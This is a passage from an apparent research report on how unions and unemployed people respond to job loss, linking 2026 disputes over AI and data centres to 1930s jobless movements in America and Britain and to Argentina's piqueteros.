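| Outside the deal | productions without a guild contract, writers whom nobody hires | port truck drivers, warehouse workers, people hoping to be hired |

The strikes probably differed in length because the damage built up at different speeds. Studios can release finished films for months after the writing stops, while a closed port holds up factories and shops within days. Most office workers threatened by AI are in a position more like the writers'.

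In 2026, the writers voted 4,282 to 456 for a new contract that renewed their AI rules. The contract also requires studios to notify the guild if they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss payment, but the contract doesn't guarantee any.

By then writers had a more immediate problem, a shortage of jobs. In its contract summary, the WGA says a shrinking industry had reduced the number of jobs, without blaming AI. As a result, more writers relied on credits from good years to keep their health insurance between jobs. The union did well for its working members in the new contract but still had to cut back on help for those out of work. The contract brings the health fund at least $321 million but makes the credits harder to earn and use. Ten credits used to provide a year of insurance. From 2027 they will provide seven and a half months under the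 main plan, although a new plan with fewer doctors keeps the old rate.

### Who can bargain at all

Union contracts with AI clauses are becoming more common. The NewsGuild, a union of American journalists, had 85 to 90 of them by July 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Some have proved enforceable. Reporters at Politico took the company to arbitration over inaccurate AI tools it had introduced without the union's permission, and managers dismantled the tools. At ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, managers must notify the union and negotiate before introducing new AI tools.

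But unions represent only 11.2% of American workers, and they are weakest in some of the jobs that AI seems most able to do. According to Axios, they represent 4.4% of workers in computer occupations and 1.1% in finance, compared with about 36% in education and libraries. A programmer usually has no union contract to enforce and no organization that could call a strike. In *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (2026), the Economic Policy Institute and the research arm of the country's main union federation call for Congress to make it easier to unionize. Unions would gain from this, but the low figures for programmers and finance workers support their point.

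### Why American unions disagreed about AI in 2026

Even well-organized workers disagreed on whether to resist. Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, need electricians, plumbers and carpenters. Construction workers move from project to project and are unemployed in between. In June 2026, private spending on non-residential building other than data centres was down nearly 8% from a year earlier (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*). In July, spending on data centres reached a record $6.5 billion and accounted for all the growth in the sector.

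The construction unions stood to lose jobs if data-centre building stopped. Their umbrella group, North America's Building Trades Unions, which represents more than three million workers, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March and a labour agreement for a large data centre in Michigan in April. In May the electricians' union asked all of its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on data-centre construction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). E&E News' *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* credits union opposition with helping to defeat bills to regulate data centres in Illinois and Pennsylvania.

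Other unions represent people who might have to work with AI or lose work to it. National Nurses United, whose leaders accuse hospitals of using AI to justify unsafe staffing, endorsed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to halt data-centre construction until Congress regulates AI at work. The president of the flight attendants' union wanted a slowdown, but the union hadn't formally backed the bill. The head of the main union for office staff called on all unions to oppose data-centre construction.

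The American Federation of Teachers took a middle position. It works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, stood beside Sanders at the bill's launch and later said the union wanted safeguards rather than a halt. An affiliate of the union, the American Association of University Professors, endorsed the halt.

All this limited what the AFL-CIO, the federation to which most of these unions belong, could ask for. At its convention in June it called for union labour on data-centre sites, for tech companies to pay their share of energy and water costs, and for rules on AI at work, but it did not ask anyone to stop building. Mills Rodrigo argues that unions must settle this dispute before they can make use of the public's hostility to data centres, which also showed in local ballot measures that year.

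Construction workers have the most leverage against AI but little reason to use it. A strike by electricians could delay a data centre directly, while a strike by nurses would mainly hurt a hospital. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) suggests that construction unions could use public opposition to data centres to demand job protection and a share of AI companies' profits. This might help other workers, but a delay would hurt the unions' own members, and many of the people they would be protecting belong to no union.

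### Tech workers after the layoffs

For years, software engineers had high pay and plenty of other job offers, and few saw a need for a union. That began to change as layoffs spread. *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026) reports that close to 400,000 tech workers lost their jobs between the start of 2025 and June 2026, more than 150,000 of them in 2026. The new interest in unions fits the European finding by Kurer and colleagues that worsening prospects make people more likely to protest, especially if they used to feel secure.

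The table shows some of the main efforts and how much each asked of the people who joined.

| Group | Size | Demand | Result by summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California IT staff | 2,100 joined a union unit, making 8,400 | protection from layoffs, a say over AI | covered by a union contract once the state recognizes the larger unit |
| Google employees | 4,500 signed a petition | job security | the chief executive did not meet them |
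| Meta employees | over 1,600 signed a petition | an end to recording their computer use to train AI | they may pause the recording for up to 30 minutes |
| People laid off by Oracle | over 600 signed a letter | better severance pay and health cover | none |

The California group is the only one of the four with a union contract. *We Just Formed the Largest Tech Union in America* (Belasco, 2026), an inside account of the campaign, reports that organizers held hundreds of conversations, knocked on hundreds of doors and ran a survey in which only 22% of respondents felt secure in their jobs. CWA says the 2,100 workers voted to join, while UPTE's *2,100 UC tech workers launch the largest tech organizing drive* says the union had gathered majority support and asked the state labour board to certify it. Either way, they were joining an existing union at a public employer, which is much easier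 than starting one at a company that is cutting thousands of jobs.

Comparing Oracle and Meta is a rough test of whether workers get more from a company while they still have their jobs. Former Oracle employees found one another through an online group with hundreds of members and wrote a joint letter. Oracle replied that it would accept only individual letters, so they sent those, and Bansal reports that nothing happened. Meta's employees got a small concession, a pause button, which fits the argument about leverage. But the button costs Meta very little, while better severance would have cost Oracle much more. Meta also didn't say that it was responding to the employees' petition, and a petition puts far less pressure on a company than a strike.

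Union membership is small compared with the number of layoffs. The 2,100 new union members in California equal about 1.4% of the tech workers who lost their jobs in the first half of the year. Of the tech unions Bansal mentions at private American companies, the largest, at the *New York Times*, has just over 700 members. Interest is growing faster than membership, and most of these groups can't yet stop any work.

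### People who are never hired

The number of jobs can still fall after a union bargains successfully. Unions worried about AI are likely to ask for *work preservation* clauses, which typically make an employer retrain its existing staff or keep a skilled workforce, as Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* explains. If the clause protects only current staff, the employer can still cut jobs by not replacing people who leave. A company with 1,000 workers that loses 5% of them each year and replaces none will have 599 after ten years, without laying anyone off.

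The loss in this example falls on the people who would have taken the 401 jobs, and no worker is displaced. Those people don't know they are the ones affected, and they have no colleagues to meet, no vote on the contract and no work to withhold. Many would be young, and if people form the habit of voting partly at work, as the Swedish evidence suggests, they would also miss some of what draws others into politics.

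Rules that set a minimum number of jobs help newcomers more than promises to keep current staff do. If a series must employ three writers and one leaves, the studio has to hire another. The dockworkers' extra job for each crane has a similar effect if employers must keep it filled. Unions have some reason to ask for such rules, because they need new members to pay dues and support pension funds. But the rules cost employers more over time than a promise not to dismiss anyone, and the members who would have to strike for them already have jobs.

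## Jobless movements in the United States and Britain between the wars

Unemployed people can't strike, but in the early 1930s jobless Americans and Britons put pressure on relief officials, landlords who evicted tenants and politicians who had to keep order in the streets. They won food, rent money and higher payments for many families, although only a few per cent of the unemployed belonged to their organizations at any one time.

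### Pressure without an employer

Americans who lost their jobs in 1929 had no unemployment insurance and could expect little relief. New York and Philadelphia gave nothing to people living outside institutions, and fourteen states denied paupers the vote. In *The unemployed workers' movement*, a chapter of their 1977 book about protest by poor Americans, Piven and Cloward argue that this treatment kept most people quiet. Asking for relief meant joining a despised group, so people blamed themselves and got by as best they could. In the San Francisco area, nearly two-thirds of the families who applied for relief in 1932 had waited at least a year after the main earner lost a regular job.

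Unemployment in the United States rose from 429,000 in October 1929 to about 4 million in January 1930, and to at least 12 million by March 1933. As whole factories and neighbourhoods lost work, some people stopped seeing unemployment as a personal failure and began to demand help.

Unemployed groups could easily put pressure on relief offices. The offices had few fixed rules about who should get what, so an official facing a crowd could change a decision on the spot. Granting a food order cost the office little, but refusing one could lead to a sit-in that stopped all other work. Officials could call the police, but many social workers hesitated to do that to people whose misery they knew. In New York, observers recorded 196 demands from unemployed groups at five relief offices over thirty days, and the offices granted 107 of them. The count doesn't show how often people succeeded when they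 came alone, so some of those families might have got help anyway.

Evictions also gave the unemployed a chance to resist. Marshals could put a family's furniture on the street, but neighbours could carry it back in as soon as the marshals left. In Detroit, it once took a hundred policemen to evict one family. Landlords also had less to gain from an eviction when few new tenants could pay the rent.

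Unemployed people could also affect strikes, because employers might hire them to replace the strikers. In Toledo in 1934, thousands of unemployed people instead supported the strikers at the Auto-Lite car-parts factory, and Piven and Cloward think this support broke the employer's resistance.

### From a day of protest to local groups

According to *Organizing the Unemployed* (Rosenzweig, 1976), the Communist Party was the first to organize the unemployed on a large scale, though it had only about 7,500 members at the start of the decade. It declared 6 March 1930 International Unemployment Day and handed out more than a million leaflets in the month before. The party claimed that 1.25 million Americans took part, but nobody knows the true number. For New York alone, the party's newspaper reported 110,000 people and the *New York Times* reported 35,000.

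In San Francisco the chief of police joined the march, but in New York police beat the crowd after the Communist leaders urged it to march on City Hall. New York's mayor then agreed to form a committee to collect money for the unemployed. After another violent demonstration in October, the city voted $1 million for relief.

Few of the people who demonstrated in March joined any organization afterwards. One party official complained that autumn that organized councils of the unemployed were "almost nonexistent" despite millions of leaflets. The party had been asking people to demonstrate in defence of the Soviet Union when they needed groceries. Late in 1930 it told its organizers to concentrate on relief and other immediate needs, and its Unemployed Councils began to win support in the big cities.

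The Socialist Party was slower to organize the unemployed. It expected education to bring about socialism in the long run, and endorsed direct organizing only in February 1932. By then, younger Socialists had already started the Chicago Workers' Committee on Unemployment, which had 25,000 members by mid-1932. Followers of A. J. Muste, a minister turned labour educator, built Unemployed Leagues in the small industrial towns of Ohio and Pennsylvania. They used patriotic symbols and worked with groups that bartered labour for food and fuel, which most other radicals despised.

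The Councils were also among the first racially mixed organizations in some southern cities. Katz's *The Chicago Unemployed Movement's Protests for Food and Housing* repeats an estimate that black people made up about a quarter of the Councils' Chicago activists in 1934 and about 7% of the city's population. The largest Chicago councils were on the South Side, where many black people lived and unemployment was highest.

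### A week in a Chicago council

A local council usually had a hall where people could rest and talk when they were tired of looking for work. If someone ran in with news of an eviction, the people in the hall marched to the address and collected others on the way. They moved the furniture back in and went home. The police found it hard to prevent these protests because nobody knew in advance where the next one would be.

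Block committees started much of the Unemployed Councils' other work. When a committee heard that a neighbour had no food, its members knocked on every door on the block, including those of people with jobs, and called a meeting to decide what to do. Often they went to the relief office together. Members also reconnected gas and electricity for people who couldn't pay, and left signs crediting the Councils. Women's committees asked for things the men tended to overlook, such as pots and pans.

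The Socialist-led Workers' Committee did similar work with less confrontation. It kept grievance committees in most of the city's relief offices and sent speakers to its branches to explain economic policy. Both organizations gave people a place to go, company and a task, which the unemployed in Marienthal had mostly lost.

The eviction protests became famous, but their total effect is uncertain. Piven and Cloward repeat a claim from a trade union's published history that such tactics returned 77,000 families to their homes in New York. Rosenzweig cites a researcher who thinks pressure from City Hall did more to stop evictions there. Katz reports that evictions in Chicago fell from 63,152 in 1932 to 8,876 in 1934 because relief had increased. Rent money from the relief office probably saved many more homes than crowds did.

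### What American protests won

The clearest gains came when a city or state had cut relief, or was about to, and changed course after a protest.

| Place and date | What happened first | Protest | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, August 1931 | police shot at least two black protesters dead at an eviction | large meetings, with about 60,000 at the funeral | a temporary halt to evictions and public work for 300 men |
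| Seattle, after the 1931 harvest | an unemployed league's barter scheme ran out of work | the league, with a claimed 12,000 members, turned to the city | $500,000 for relief, which the league itself gave out |
| Atlanta, June 1932 | officials decided to drop 23,000 families from relief | 1,000 people at the courthouse | officials withdrew the decision and found more money |
| Chicago, October 1932 | the mayor announced a 50% cut | a march of 10,000 to 50,000 people | a federal loan of $6.3 million, and no cut |
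| Colorado, early 1934 | the state didn't pay its share, so federal money stopped | crowds looted food stores and stormed the state senate | a state relief bill two weeks later |
| Chicago, November 1934 | the city cut food allowances by 10% | a large demonstration | the city restored the allowances |

Katz argues that quick reversals like these are unusually good evidence, because little else can have changed between the two decisions. The argument is convincing for Atlanta and for the Chicago food allowances. It is weaker for October 1932, because an Illinois official had obtained the federal loan before the march. The march had been public knowledge for some time, however, so it may still have made the official's request more urgent.

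A list of successes can't show how often protests failed. Massad notes in *Disruption, Organization, and Reform* that protesters who occupied four state capitols in 1935 met with arrests and public condemnation and won no concessions. Some gains also didn't last. Seattle's league helped elect a mayor who had promised to tax huge fortunes, but once in office he took relief away from the league and threatened to use machine guns on demonstrators.

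### Britain's marches and the 1935 standstill

Mass unemployment came to Britain almost a decade earlier than to the United States. The rate rose from 0.8% in April 1920 to 23% in May 1921, according to Richards's *Mobilizing the Powerless* (2002). By November 1921, about half a million unemployed people had no benefit. Communists founded what became the National Unemployed Workers' Movement that year, and its main leader was Wal Hannington, an engineering worker.

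Britain had national unemployment insurance, so much of the movement's everyday work dealt with the rules for getting benefit. Its local officers helped people with their claims and spoke for them before the Courts of Referees, the tribunals that heard disputes over refused benefit. In the 1920s, these disputes were often about whether a claimant was "genuinely seeking work". Without the movement, claimants might have had an experienced advocate only through a union.

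Britain's National Unemployed Workers' Movement was known for its hunger marches. About 2,000 people walked to London in October 1922 and formed the core of a demonstration of 70,000. Five more national marches followed between 1929 and 1936. The largest, in 1932, opposed the *means test*, which reduced or stopped payments to people who had used up their insurance if others in their household had income. Several days of fighting with the police in London left 75 people badly injured, but the government kept the test. The marches drew attention to unemployment, but few concessions can be traced to them.

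The movement's greatest success came in early 1935. Until then, local committees had decided how much to pay people whose insurance benefit had run out, and some paid more than the government liked. A new national body, the Unemployment Assistance Board, took over on 7 January with its own payment scales, and many families in South Wales, Scotland and northern England lost money. On 3 February, by common estimates, about 300,000 people marched in South Wales, and the next day a crowd with many women at its head wrecked the board's office in Merthyr Tydfil. On 5 February the government gave in and announced that families would receive either the old payment or the new one, whichever was higher.

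This standstill lasted until November 1936, when the government began to phase in revised scales. Like the quick reversals in American cities, the standstill is hard to explain without the protests. The cuts came from a named national body on a known date, so protesters could easily see whom to blame and what to demand.

Miners' unions, churches and Labour politicians joined the protests and helped the unemployed win the standstill. The government also had to face an election within two years, and it held one in November 1935, while the standstill was still in force. The national leaders of the unions and the Labour Party had usually kept their distance from Hannington's movement because its leaders were Communists. The 1935 protests were so large partly because many local union and Labour members did not keep their distance.

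### How many of the unemployed joined

Membership figures are rough for both countries. The American Councils had no formal members or dues until February 1934 and counted supporters instead. People also joined to get relief and left once they had it. The table uses Rosenzweig's estimate of about 15.1 million unemployed Americans in March 1933 and a figure of about 10 million for 1936.

| Organization | Date | Members | Source of the figure | Share of the unemployed |
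|---|---|---|---|---|
| All American groups, active core | 1933 | 100,000 | Rosenzweig | 0.7% |
| Unemployed Councils | 1933 | 150,000 | their own claim | 1.0% |
| Workers Alliance of America | 1936 | 300,000 | outside estimates | 3% |
| Workers Alliance of America | 1936 | 600,000 | its own claim | 6% |
| Two main groups in Chicago | about 1932 | 47,000 | their own claims | 6% of the unemployed in Cook County |
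| National Unemployed Workers' Movement | early 1930s | 50,000 | rough estimate of paying members | 1.7% |
| National Unemployed Workers' Movement | early 1930s | 100,000 | its leaders' highest claims | 3.3% |

The British shares are based on three million unemployed, the official number in the worst of the slump. *United We Eat*, an article from the period, also put American membership at about 100,000. The shares for the Workers Alliance, the national organization that most American groups later joined, are probably a little too high, because some of its members had public works jobs.

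Even by the highest membership estimates, more than nine in ten unemployed people did not belong to a jobless organization. Because turnover was high, more people took part than were on the membership rolls at any one time. If the average member stayed for six months, an organization with a steady 100,000 members would have taken in 200,000 new ones each year. Piven and Cloward quote Rosenzweig's estimate that at least two million Americans took part in the movement in some way during the 1930s, but they note that the estimate came without evidence.

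Many people stayed away because the jobless groups were radical. Workers in New Haven told an economist at the time that they remembered radical views being a sure way to lose ground at work. A more patriotic appeal could reach many people. In January 1932 James Cox, a Catholic priest from Pittsburgh, led at least 12,000 unemployed people to Washington, where they sang the national anthem and waved American flags. The Communists' national march the month before had brought 1,600, although its organizers had limited it to elected delegates. Small shopkeepers paid for much of Cox's march. That summer, more than 20,000 unemployed veterans went to Washington to ask for early payment of a war bonus, and one historian describes most of them as middle-aged and middle-class.

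### Did organizing waste the moment?

Piven and Cloward argue that poor people win by disruption, and can cause it on a large scale only during brief periods when many of them are ready to defy the authorities. On this view, organizers who use such a period to recruit members, write constitutions and lobby politicians give up their only source of power. Mattick (1938), a Marxist writer, had made part of the argument much earlier. He credited the new welfare policies to unrest among ordinary people and observed that organizations of the unemployed liked to see the policies as their own work.

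Their main example is the Workers Alliance. Socialist-led groups and others founded it in Washington in early 1935, and the Communist Councils joined in April 1936. Its chairman, David Lasser, was a Socialist, and its organizational secretary, Herbert Benjamin, was a Communist. The Alliance drafted a $6 billion relief bill, which Congress rejected by a wide margin. In 1937 it sent a march to Washington to support another measure, but Congress had gone home two days before the marchers arrived. Lasser later said the Alliance had an agreement with Harry Hopkins, the head of federal relief, "always to ask for more". Hopkins could refuse, and often did.

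Meanwhile, the local groups were losing influence over the relief offices. New York officials limited delegations to between three and five people, met them no more than once every two weeks and gave out no relief while they were in the building. In Pennsylvania, groups had to submit each complaint at a weekly meeting, on a separate form and in duplicate. Most leaders accepted such rules because they hoped to gain a regular say in policy. But people had joined because the groups could get them food or rent money at once. Piven and Cloward argue that the Alliance "did not win as much as it could, while it could", and that when the groups could no longer get this help, they lost their members and with them the ability to threaten anyone.

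The timing only partly fits this account. The sociologist Valocchi re-examined the thesis in 1990 and, Katz reports, found that the movement was largest in 1933. The Alliance was founded two years later, so it can't have started the decline. In January 1933, Chicago officials stopped admitting delegations to local relief offices and sent them to a central complaints office instead. The groups boycotted the new office before giving in. There, at least, the disruption ended because the authorities stopped it, not because the organizers chose to give it up.

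Valocchi also found that some councils with more independence from the Communist Party had more members and less turnover, and that some independent councils stayed active after 1933. This suggests that an organization's effect depends on who controls it and what it does locally. Katz rightly adds that we need more research on why these councils lasted, since conditions in their towns may also have been different.

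Massad objects to contrasting disruption with organization. The March 1930 demonstrations were among the most disruptive of the decade, and a disciplined party had planned them for weeks. Britain fits Piven and Cloward's argument even less well. The National Unemployed Workers' Movement had had a headquarters, branches and dues for years, yet in 1935 it was still helping to bring huge crowds into the streets. Richards concludes from both countries that Piven and Cloward exaggerate how much organization moderates poor people's movements.

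Benjamin wrote to Piven and Cloward to object. He said that the Alliance had besieged hostile members of Congress in their offices, and that fighting for better rules was worth more than disrupting a relief office over one person's grievance. He also credited the Alliance with unemployment insurance and social security. Piven and Cloward replied that Congress had passed those laws in 1935, before the Alliance existed. That is not quite right, because they date its founding conference to early 1935 in their own chapter, and the Social Security Act became law that August. But an organization a few months old can't have contributed much to so large a law, and Rosenzweig more plausibly credits the earlier protests with helping to revive the idea of unemployment insurance.

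Piven and Cloward answered their reviewers in the 1979 paperback of *Poor People's Movements*. According to Massad, they said their real target was the strategy of forming "mass membership bureaucracies", and seemed to retreat from condemning organization in general. This narrower claim is easier to defend. When unemployment jumped again in the winter of 1937–38, protests broke out in places such as Grand Rapids, Kalamazoo and Spokane, while New York and Chicago, where the Alliance had been strong, stayed fairly quiet. But differences in local relief or in the new layoffs could also explain this pattern, and Piven and Cloward don't rule them out.

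### How far relief followed unrest, elections and need

American spending on relief grew enormously during these years, according to the figures that Piven and Cloward give.

| Year | Spending on relief |
|---|---|
| 1929 | $71 million |
| 1932 | $317 million |
| 1933 | $794 million |
| 1934 | $1,489 million |
| 1935 | $1,834 million |

In one account, relief grew because protests forced cities to give more of it. The cost pushed the cities towards bankruptcy, and mayors and bankers then begged Washington for money. The unrest also carried over into the election of November 1932, in which Franklin Roosevelt defeated President Hoover. In May 1933, Congress created a federal relief programme with an initial $500 million.

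Massad doubts that protest drove up relief spending. Spending rose almost everywhere, by an average of about 250% per city between 1929 and 1931, and several of the cities that spent the most don't appear in Piven and Cloward's account of protests. In Muncie, Indiana, relief costs rose by 600% between 1929 and 1933 without any protest. Unrest elsewhere may have had some influence, since some people in Muncie feared that radicalism might spread there, but a quarter of the town's factory workers had lost their jobs by 1930, which was reason enough to spend more.

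Two of Massad's other points are weaker. Massad notes that relief spending fell in the four months after the March 1930 demonstrations, but it fell every spring, so what matters is whether it fell less than usual. Massad also says that later protests were infrequent and mostly in New York, Chicago and Detroit. But the Communist Party and its Councils took part in 107 protests in 47 cities in 1930 and 389 in 138 cities in 1932, when those three cities accounted for about half the total. Even these figures miss many protests. They include only 42 in Chicago in 1932, while two researchers who studied the city at the time counted 566 demonstrations.

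Relief spending rose most after the election. New York, Seattle and Chicago together found less than $8 million after protests, whereas national spending rose by $477 million between 1932 and 1933 alone. Need alone can't explain the timing, because people were already desperate in 1932, when relief came to less than $27 per unemployed person for the whole year. The change of government was decisive. Protest probably helped make relief an election issue, but Massad's simpler explanation is that the same discontent led some people to protest and many more to vote Democratic. Massad also notes that Piven and Cloward, in an earlier book, had themselves attributed federal relief to competition between the parties.

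Once Congress had approved relief money, protest helped people get it. Colorado and Illinois both lost federal relief because they hadn't paid their share, and both state legislatures provided the money after the unemployed demonstrated. Unrest therefore seems to have mattered most for whether a particular city or state paid, and elections for how much money was available.

Elections didn't protect the gains for long. In October 1934 Roosevelt announced that direct federal relief should end, and he replaced it with public works that at their peak employed only about one in four of the unemployed. Many of the others had to return to state and local relief, which some places had abolished. Roosevelt still won in a landslide in 1936, because most unemployed people had no better party to vote for and many were grateful for what he had done.

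### Why the movements faded

Repression made taking part dangerous from the start. American police arrested more than 4,000 people at radical demonstrations in the five months after March 1930. In March 1932, police in Dearborn, Michigan, shot and killed four people on a march to a Ford factory. About sixty thousand people joined the funeral procession, so violence could also increase turnout. But over time, beatings and arrests probably discouraged the cautious majority, and they gave the Communists, who were more willing to face the police, a larger role in the movement that remained.

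Party leaders also used the groups for their own purposes. In 1934 the American Communist Party moved some of its organizers from the Unemployed Councils into factories. The next year it began seeking alliances with liberals, and its members became less willing to attack Roosevelt's officials. A former head of the New York Alliance blamed its collapse on this reluctance to demonstrate against politicians who refused to expand public works. Muste's followers lost much of their small-town support as they moved towards revolutionary politics.

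Rosenzweig doubts that better leadership would have changed much. The Communists, Socialists and Musteites used different tactics and recruited different people, yet none did markedly better than the others. All of them had to keep replacing members who found work. Employers tended to hire the most capable people first, and these were often the groups' leaders.

Public works drew away more of them. Two leaders of the Chicago Workers' Committee took jobs with the federal relief agency, and Lasser joined the Works Progress Administration (WPA), the main public works programme, in 1940. The Alliance dissolved a year later. The WPA had also given some unemployed people an employer again, and *Contesting the Status of Relief Workers during the New Deal* (2016) examines how this influenced their political activity. Strikers on earlier public works in West Virginia had raised their pay from 35 to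 45 cents an hour, but Roosevelt declared strikes on work relief illegal and allowed officials to replace anyone who walked out. With millions waiting for a place, WPA workers had little leverage in a strike.

In Britain, unemployment fell as the economy recovered and the government rearmed. The National Unemployed Workers' Movement held its last national march in 1936 and suspended its activities when war began in 1939.

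Many American members continued organizing in unions. Sam Brugos, who led a council in Cleveland, had no experience of unions or radical politics before the Depression. He told an interviewer that as soon as he found a job, he would "join a union and organize a strike". Several leaders of the new industrial unions of the late 1930s had first learned to organize among the unemployed.

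## Argentina's organizations of unemployed workers since the 1990s

The American and British jobless movements of the 1930s faded as their members found work. Argentina's *piqueteros*, unemployed people who block roads to demand work or income, appeared in 1996, and organizations like theirs were still marching in October 2026. For much of that time, these organizations also handed out places on government relief programmes, which helps explain why they lasted and is what their critics most object to.

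### Layoffs in the oil towns

Argentines were not used to mass unemployment. The rate was 3.4% in the mid-1970s and 6.9% in 1991, when President Carlos Menem was selling state companies and opening the country to imports. By 1995 it had reached 18.6%. *In the Shadow of the Neoliberal Reforms* (Torre 2016), a history of the unemployed workers' movement, estimates that 195,000 workers at the big state companies lost their jobs between 1989 and 1995.

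Most union leaders were loyal to Menem's Peronist party and did little to oppose the layoffs. In return, unions got to manage workers' shares in the privatized companies and kept control of their health insurance funds. Unemployment insurance reached only about 5% of the unemployed in 1996, since three out of four had worked informally and didn't qualify.

The first revolts came in two remote pairs of oil towns, Cutral-Có and Plaza Huincul in the south and Tartagal and General Mosconi in the north. The state oil company, YPF, had provided well-paid jobs, housing, hospitals and sports clubs there. After it was privatized in 1992, YPF dismissed a large part of its staff with generous severance pay. Some of the dismissed workers set up small firms to supply YPF, but most of these firms were bankrupt four years later.

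In June 1996 the provincial governor suspended plans for a fertilizer plant that might have brought some work back to Cutral-Có. A local radio station called on people to gather on the national highway, and as many as 20,000 kept the road closed for a week.

Torre contrasts the oil workers with 6,200 steelworkers who lost their jobs at another privatized company in 1991. The steelworkers also put their severance pay into kiosks and taxis that failed, but they lived in an industrial area and could hope for another factory job. The oil workers had no such hope, and the shopkeepers, teachers and politicians in their towns were in trouble too. This can't be the whole explanation, because Marienthal also depended on one employer and its people mostly withdrew. One difference is that the people of Cutral-Có were reacting to a recent decision by an official who could still change it.

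### What the blockades won

In 1996 the government also launched Plan Trabajar, which gave unemployed people temporary jobs on local public works. According to *Popular Mobilization and Geographic Distributive Paths* (Lodola 2003), a job normally lasted up to six months and paid 150 to 250 pesos, then worth the same in dollars. It became usual for protesters to reopen a blocked road in exchange for places on the programme.

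| Blockade | What the protesters got |
|---|---|
| Cutral-Có and Plaza Huincul, June 1996 (7 days) | more time for shopkeepers to pay their debts, and a promise of aid for the unemployed that officials were slow to keep |
| Cutral-Có and Plaza Huincul, about April 1997 | 1,500 places |
| Tartagal and General Mosconi, May 1997 (7 days) | 4,000 places, unemployment payments for 1,000 people, 1,400 permanent jobs with oil firms |
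| La Matanza, June 2000 (6 days) | the return of places that the government had cut, and food aid |
| La Matanza, November 2000 (6 days) | more places, food, medicine and school repairs |
| La Matanza, May 2001 (16 days) | more places and other aid |

Blocking roads gave people without an employer a form of leverage. Torre compares the tactic to the Luddites' machine breaking. It was also risky, and one person died when police tried to clear the road at Cutral-Có in 1997. About 10,000 people then came out and forced the police back.

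Officials often failed to deliver what they promised, which kept the protests going. The second blockades at Cutral-Có and in La Matanza both followed broken agreements.

### The organizers of Greater Buenos Aires

La Matanza is a district of 1.3 million people in Greater Buenos Aires, the ring of suburbs around the capital where about a third of Argentines live. Conditions for organizing were much less favourable there than in the oil towns. The unemployed included former factory workers, builders, domestic workers and young people who had never had a job. They had lost work at different times and had no common employer to blame. Many were ashamed, and one activist recalled neighbours who didn't want to admit they could no longer pay for electricity. Peronist *brokers*, local party workers who handed out food and medicine in exchange for political support, already dominated most neighbourhoods.

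The organizers were rarely beginners. Luis D'Elía, a teacher and Catholic activist, had led an occupation of vacant land in 1986. He later headed the Land and Housing Federation (FTV), which belonged to a dissident union confederation, the CTA. Juan Carlos Alderete had been a union delegate in a dairy factory, a political prisoner under the military dictatorship, and the leader of a land occupation. He lost his job in 1995 and later led the local branch of the Combative Class Current (CCC), which had ties to a small Maoist party. Both men had learned from the land occupations how to run a neighbourhood association and bargain with a town hall.

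In July 1997 Alderete's association blocked traffic and got a promise of seventy places. Local Peronist bosses then gave some of the places to people they chose themselves. The association surveyed the neighbourhood, drew up its own list of people in need and occupied the town hall to make officials keep their promise.

Torre concludes that unemployed people mostly "are mobilized instead of mobilizing themselves". That is convincing for the suburbs but less so for Cutral-Có, where thousands of people blocked the road without any organization of the unemployed. Experienced organizers seem to have mattered more for whether protests produced a lasting organization. The Cutral-Có protests produced none, while in General Mosconi former oil workers with a union background founded one that led protests for years.

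### How a work programme encouraged protest

Garay (2007), in *Social Policy and Collective Action*, argued that the design of the relief programme Plan Trabajar encouraged poor people to organize, although many scholars expected such programmes to keep them quiet or tie them to party brokers. There were far fewer places than applicants, and no clear rule determined who got or kept one, so people who missed out could blame favouritism rather than themselves. Laid-off workers and people who had never had a contract now wanted places from the same officials. Community associations could also run projects under the programme, which gave people a reason to join one.

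According to Garay, the government agreed to negotiate only after associations had blocked roads. When it granted more places, other groups learned that blockades worked. The associations also had a reason to cooperate, because separately they would have lost places to the stronger party machines, according to *Garay 2007* (2014), a reader's notes on Garay's article.

By either of two estimates, most unemployed people had no place in the programme. According to a summary of *Social policy and collective action*, it covered 8% of the unemployed, while Lodola gives an average of 20% and a peak of 47% in some provinces. Part of the difference could come from counting everyone who had a place during a year instead of only those who had one at a given moment.

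The organizations gave the places they won mainly to people who had taken part. Activists walked along the picket lines with a register, and people who had attended more often moved up the list. The organizations excused some absences and made exceptions for people in extreme need. One CCC leader defended the rule by saying that "he who wants fish must get wet". Without such a rule, people could have stayed at home and still hoped for a place.

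The blockades also gave people company. About 3,000 people took part in the November 2000 blockade in La Matanza, and many lived in tents beside the road. They worked cooking and security shifts, held a daily assembly and mass, and had music in the evenings. For six days they had much of the routine and common purpose that Jahoda thought people lose along with a job.

### Cuts, new rules and more blockades

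President Fernando de la Rúa, who was not a Peronist, took office in December 1999 and unintentionally strengthened the movement. His government cut Plan Trabajar to about 50,000 places, which angered both the unemployed and the Peronist brokers who had been distributing them. Some brokers supported the blockade of November 2000. The government stalled until the CTA, the truck drivers and other unions threatened a general strike, so pressure from employed workers helped win that dispute.

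De la Rúa also tried to weaken the brokers by letting non-governmental organizations receive places directly. Groups of unemployed people quickly registered as such organizations, which let them put members to work in their own bakeries, soup kitchens and vegetable gardens. They also collected small contributions from people who held places.

This sequence requires a slight change to Garay's argument. Lodola notes that the original rules already allowed non-governmental organizations to propose projects, but in Torre's account town halls controlled the places in the programme until De la Rúa's reform. The early groups therefore grew mainly by forcing mayors to give them places, and only later by running the programme themselves.

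The table shows Torre's figures for the national programmes alongside the number of road blockades given in *Criminalización y represión de la protesta social* (2001), a report by the Argentine human rights organization CELS. From 2002, the programme figures are for Plan Trabajar's much larger successor.

| Year | People on the programme | Road blockades |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 62,000 | no figure |
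| 1997 | 126,000 | 104 |
| 1998 | 116,000 | about one a week |
| 1999 | 105,000 | about two every three days |
| 2000 | about 50,000 after the cuts | at least one a day |
| End of 2002 | 2 million | no figure |
| 2005 | 1.5 million | no figure |
| 2007 | 750,000 | no figure |

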